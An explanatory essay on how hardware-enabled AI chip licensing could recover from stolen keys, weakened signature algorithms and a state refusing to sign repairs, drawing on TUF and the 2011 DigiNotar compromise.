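TUF also handles the case where a thief has signed a list with a very high version number, which would make every genuine list look out of date. When the root holders replace the keys for the timestamp and snapshot roles, the updating software deletes its stored lists and starts counting again. Petrie's 2024 chips would need something similar because they reject any licence whose ID is not higher than the last one's. The maker's new firmware should therefore start a separate count for each licence key.

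TUF assumes that whoever runs the software wants genuine updates, but a chip's owner may not. The root list can carry an expiry date so that a chip eventually stops if it doesn't receive a newer list, but then every chip stops if the root holders don't meet in time to issue one.

Someone also has to install the first root list. If the list is in ordinary firmware, the maker can replace it and overrule all five holders. Fixing the list's fingerprint in the permanent start-up code would prevent that. Nobody could then change the fingerprint, but the holders could still replace every key on the list as long as three of the original root keys were safe.

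### The takeover of DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signed certificates confirming which public keys belonged to which websites. Browsers and operating systems contained a list of these authorities and accepted any certificate signed by one of them. The Dutch government used DigiNotar for its websites.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar's servers and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one on 10 July that covered Google's websites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July. It cancelled the false certificates it found but missed the Google one, and did not tell the public. In late August an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in and found that users at about 300,000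 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had probably encountered the false Google certificate.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in tamper-resistant devices. The intruder apparently didn't need to copy the keys, because he or she could use them through DigiNotar's servers. The intruder had also tampered with the records, so DigiNotar could not list everything its keys had signed, and cancelling false certificates one at a time was not enough.

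On 3 September the Dutch government announced that it no longer trusted DigiNotar's certificates and was taking over the company's operations. The takeover gave it control of the staff, the building and the keys, but it could not make browsers reject DigiNotar certificates. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft could do that by releasing software that removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate issuers, and all three had begun to act several days before the takeover. Mozilla initially exempted the Dutch government's certificates, but ended the exemption after seeing Fox-IT's findings.

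On 6 September Microsoft released an update that blocked DigiNotar's certificates on every supported version of Windows. At the Dutch government's request, it delayed automatic delivery in the Netherlands by a week so that public bodies could replace their certificates. Dutch users could install the update by hand in the meantime. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

If an intruder captured a chip regulator's signing servers, the police could take back the building, but chips would still accept the forged licences. Like the browser makers, the chip maker would have to restore control, because only its firmware could remove the regulator's public key. If the regulator were one of several key holders under a 3-of-5 rule, the others could remove it themselves. If the intruder captured the chip maker, there might be no higher body able to remove it.

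The regulator would also face the conflict over timing that led to the Dutch request. Suppose that every chip has a weekly licence and one spare. If new firmware rejects the old key immediately, lawful chips will stop unless new licences arrive with it. Accepting both keys for two weeks avoids this but gives the intruder two more weeks to use the old key. It would be better to send new licences with the firmware and stop accepting the old key at once. Signing the licences shouldn't take long, since a server that signs about 23,000 a second, the rate Petrie's 2025 design needs, could sign one for each of a million chips in 43 seconds.

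The browser makers also had the advantage that their updates protected the people who installed them, so few users had a reason to refuse. A chip maker would lack this advantage.

### When the algorithm weakens

A thief who steals one key can forge signatures only for that key, but someone who finds a weakness in a signature algorithm may be able to forge them for every key that uses it. Replacing a key with a new one for the same algorithm doesn't help in that case.

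The main security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design use ECDSA, a common signature algorithm that a large enough quantum computer could break, though no publicly known machine is large enough. Governments want users to move to algorithms that should resist such computers. Among these, the main US standard for signatures is ML-DSA, whose security relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

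On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in time that grows much more slowly than exponentially with their size. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised users to keep moving to quantum-resistant algorithms. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

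A separate set of discoveries, still unpublished, concerns cryptography now in use. The Record reported in December 2026 that these discoveries had led US officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings.

The officials advise designers to stop using older algorithms such as ECDSA sooner, while the panel expects attacks on the leading replacement to improve. A chip that leaves the factory in 2027 might still be in use in 2032. If its circuits can check signatures from only one algorithm, the designer has to guess which algorithm will stay secure that long.

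Signatures based on hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint, are a more conservative choice because they don't depend on lattices or on the mathematics behind ECDSA. In 2022, the US National Security Agency recommended them for signing firmware and told operators of national security systems to finish switching to them by 2030.

Hash-based signatures suit firmware much better than licences. In the types that the NSA recommended, a private key consists of many one-time keys, and using one of them twice could let someone forge a signature. In one of these types, LMS, a single tree of one-time keys can sign at most 2^25 messages, or about 33.5 million. That is more than a chip maker would ever need for firmware, but a server signing 23,000 licences a second would reach the limit in 24 minutes. Layering trees raises the limit, but keeping several copies of a key, which is the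 usual advice, is still dangerous because a signing device restored from an old copy may reuse a one-time key.

Other quantum-resistant signatures avoid this problem but are larger. An ECDSA signature can be 64 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. For a chip with 1,000 security blocks, the signatures for one round of licences would grow from 64 kilobytes to 2.4 megabytes. A data centre could easily handle the extra data, but checking the signatures would probably take many more gates than the 9,000 needed for ECDSA.

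Petrie would put several types of block in each chip, some quantum-resistant and some using no cryptography. Because a chip needs nearly all its blocks to work properly, someone who could forge ECDSA signatures would still have to get past the other types. This protects the chip without anyone having to repair it.

One type of block would use no cryptography and would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. Someone who recorded 100 licences over five years would know at most half the secret, and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all 2^25 possibilities at one a second would take 388 days. The estimate assumes chips seldom restart, because each restart requires another licence and reveals more of the secret.

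In the 2024 design, the maker can change the licence algorithm with a firmware update, as long as the firmware's own signatures are still secure. If an owner could forge those signatures, they could install firmware with no licence check, and the permanent start-up code would accept it. That code is therefore the best place for the most conservative signature algorithm. It could also require signatures from two unrelated algorithms, as version 2 of the Caliptra design does for firmware, so that a forger would have to break both. Petrie and Aarne also recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates to jointly governed chips, and note that AI could speed up progress in quantum computing.

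### A repair that one state won't sign

Recovery is easiest when chips have no off-switch, because there is no licence key to steal and owners have good reason to install a firmware repair that protects them. If the chip requires the owner's signature on firmware as well as the maker's, a thief with only the maker's key can't install anything, but an owner who has lost their own key can't install the repair either.

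A national authority could replace a licence key quickly, because only the regulator and the chip maker would have to act. The weak point is the maker's highest key. If someone steals that key, the government can take over the company, as the Dutch government did with DigiNotar, but it won't gain a key that can override the stolen one.

Under joint control, the state that caused the problem may have to approve the repair. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as one of the more worrying possibilities for a chip-enforced agreement. Suppose the rules limit the size of training runs, and any two of states A, B and C can extend them, but all three must sign any change. If A caused the problem, B and C would still need A's signature for any repair that changed the rules.

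1. C secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the limit.
2. A and B discover the flaw and write a repair, but C refuses to sign it.
3. A and B extend the current rules to keep their chips running. Their chips still have the flaw and still obey the limit.
4. A and B ask to lift the limit on their own chips. C refuses to sign that too.

C can now train models of any size while its rivals can't. If an extension also needed C's signature, C could lock its rivals' chips completely.

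Even C's signature would not solve the problem, because C owns the freed chips and could choose not to install the repair on them. The repair would mainly stop others, such as criminals with stolen chips, from using the same flaw. A and B urgently need a way out of the limit.

How much time they have depends on the type of flaw. If C has to tamper with each chip by hand, 100 technicians who each free one chip a day would take almost three years to free 100,000. Aarne and Petrie can't rule out a firmware flaw that would let C free large numbers of chips very quickly.

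A weakness in the signature algorithm could be worse, because it might let C forge the signatures of A and B and change the rules alone on any chip it could reach. One side may well learn of such a weakness before the others. The American companies behind the December statement had told the US government about the weaknesses they found. A foreign approver would have reason to worry about future weaknesses, whether or not those ones affect signatures.

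If any two states could approve a repair, they could use that power to outvote the third whenever they liked, which the unanimity rule was meant to prevent. This is because firmware can contain any rule, and a chip can't distinguish a genuine repair from a new restriction on C.

A narrower emergency power might work better. All three states could agree in advance that any two may raise the limit on training runs for everyone. Two states could misuse this power to abandon the limit without any evidence of cheating, which would be dangerous if the limit was preventing a catastrophe, but the power would not let them stop anyone's chips. The states would have to put this rule on the chips before a compromise, since C would probably refuse to sign it afterwards.

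Once the states have dealt with the immediate danger, they still have to decide whether to trust each other again. Aarne and Petrie point out that finding one secret data centre raises the question of how many others exist. They suggest that the state that cheated could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. Inspectors would need a reliable register of chips to know how many to look for, but C may have kept some of its chips off the register.
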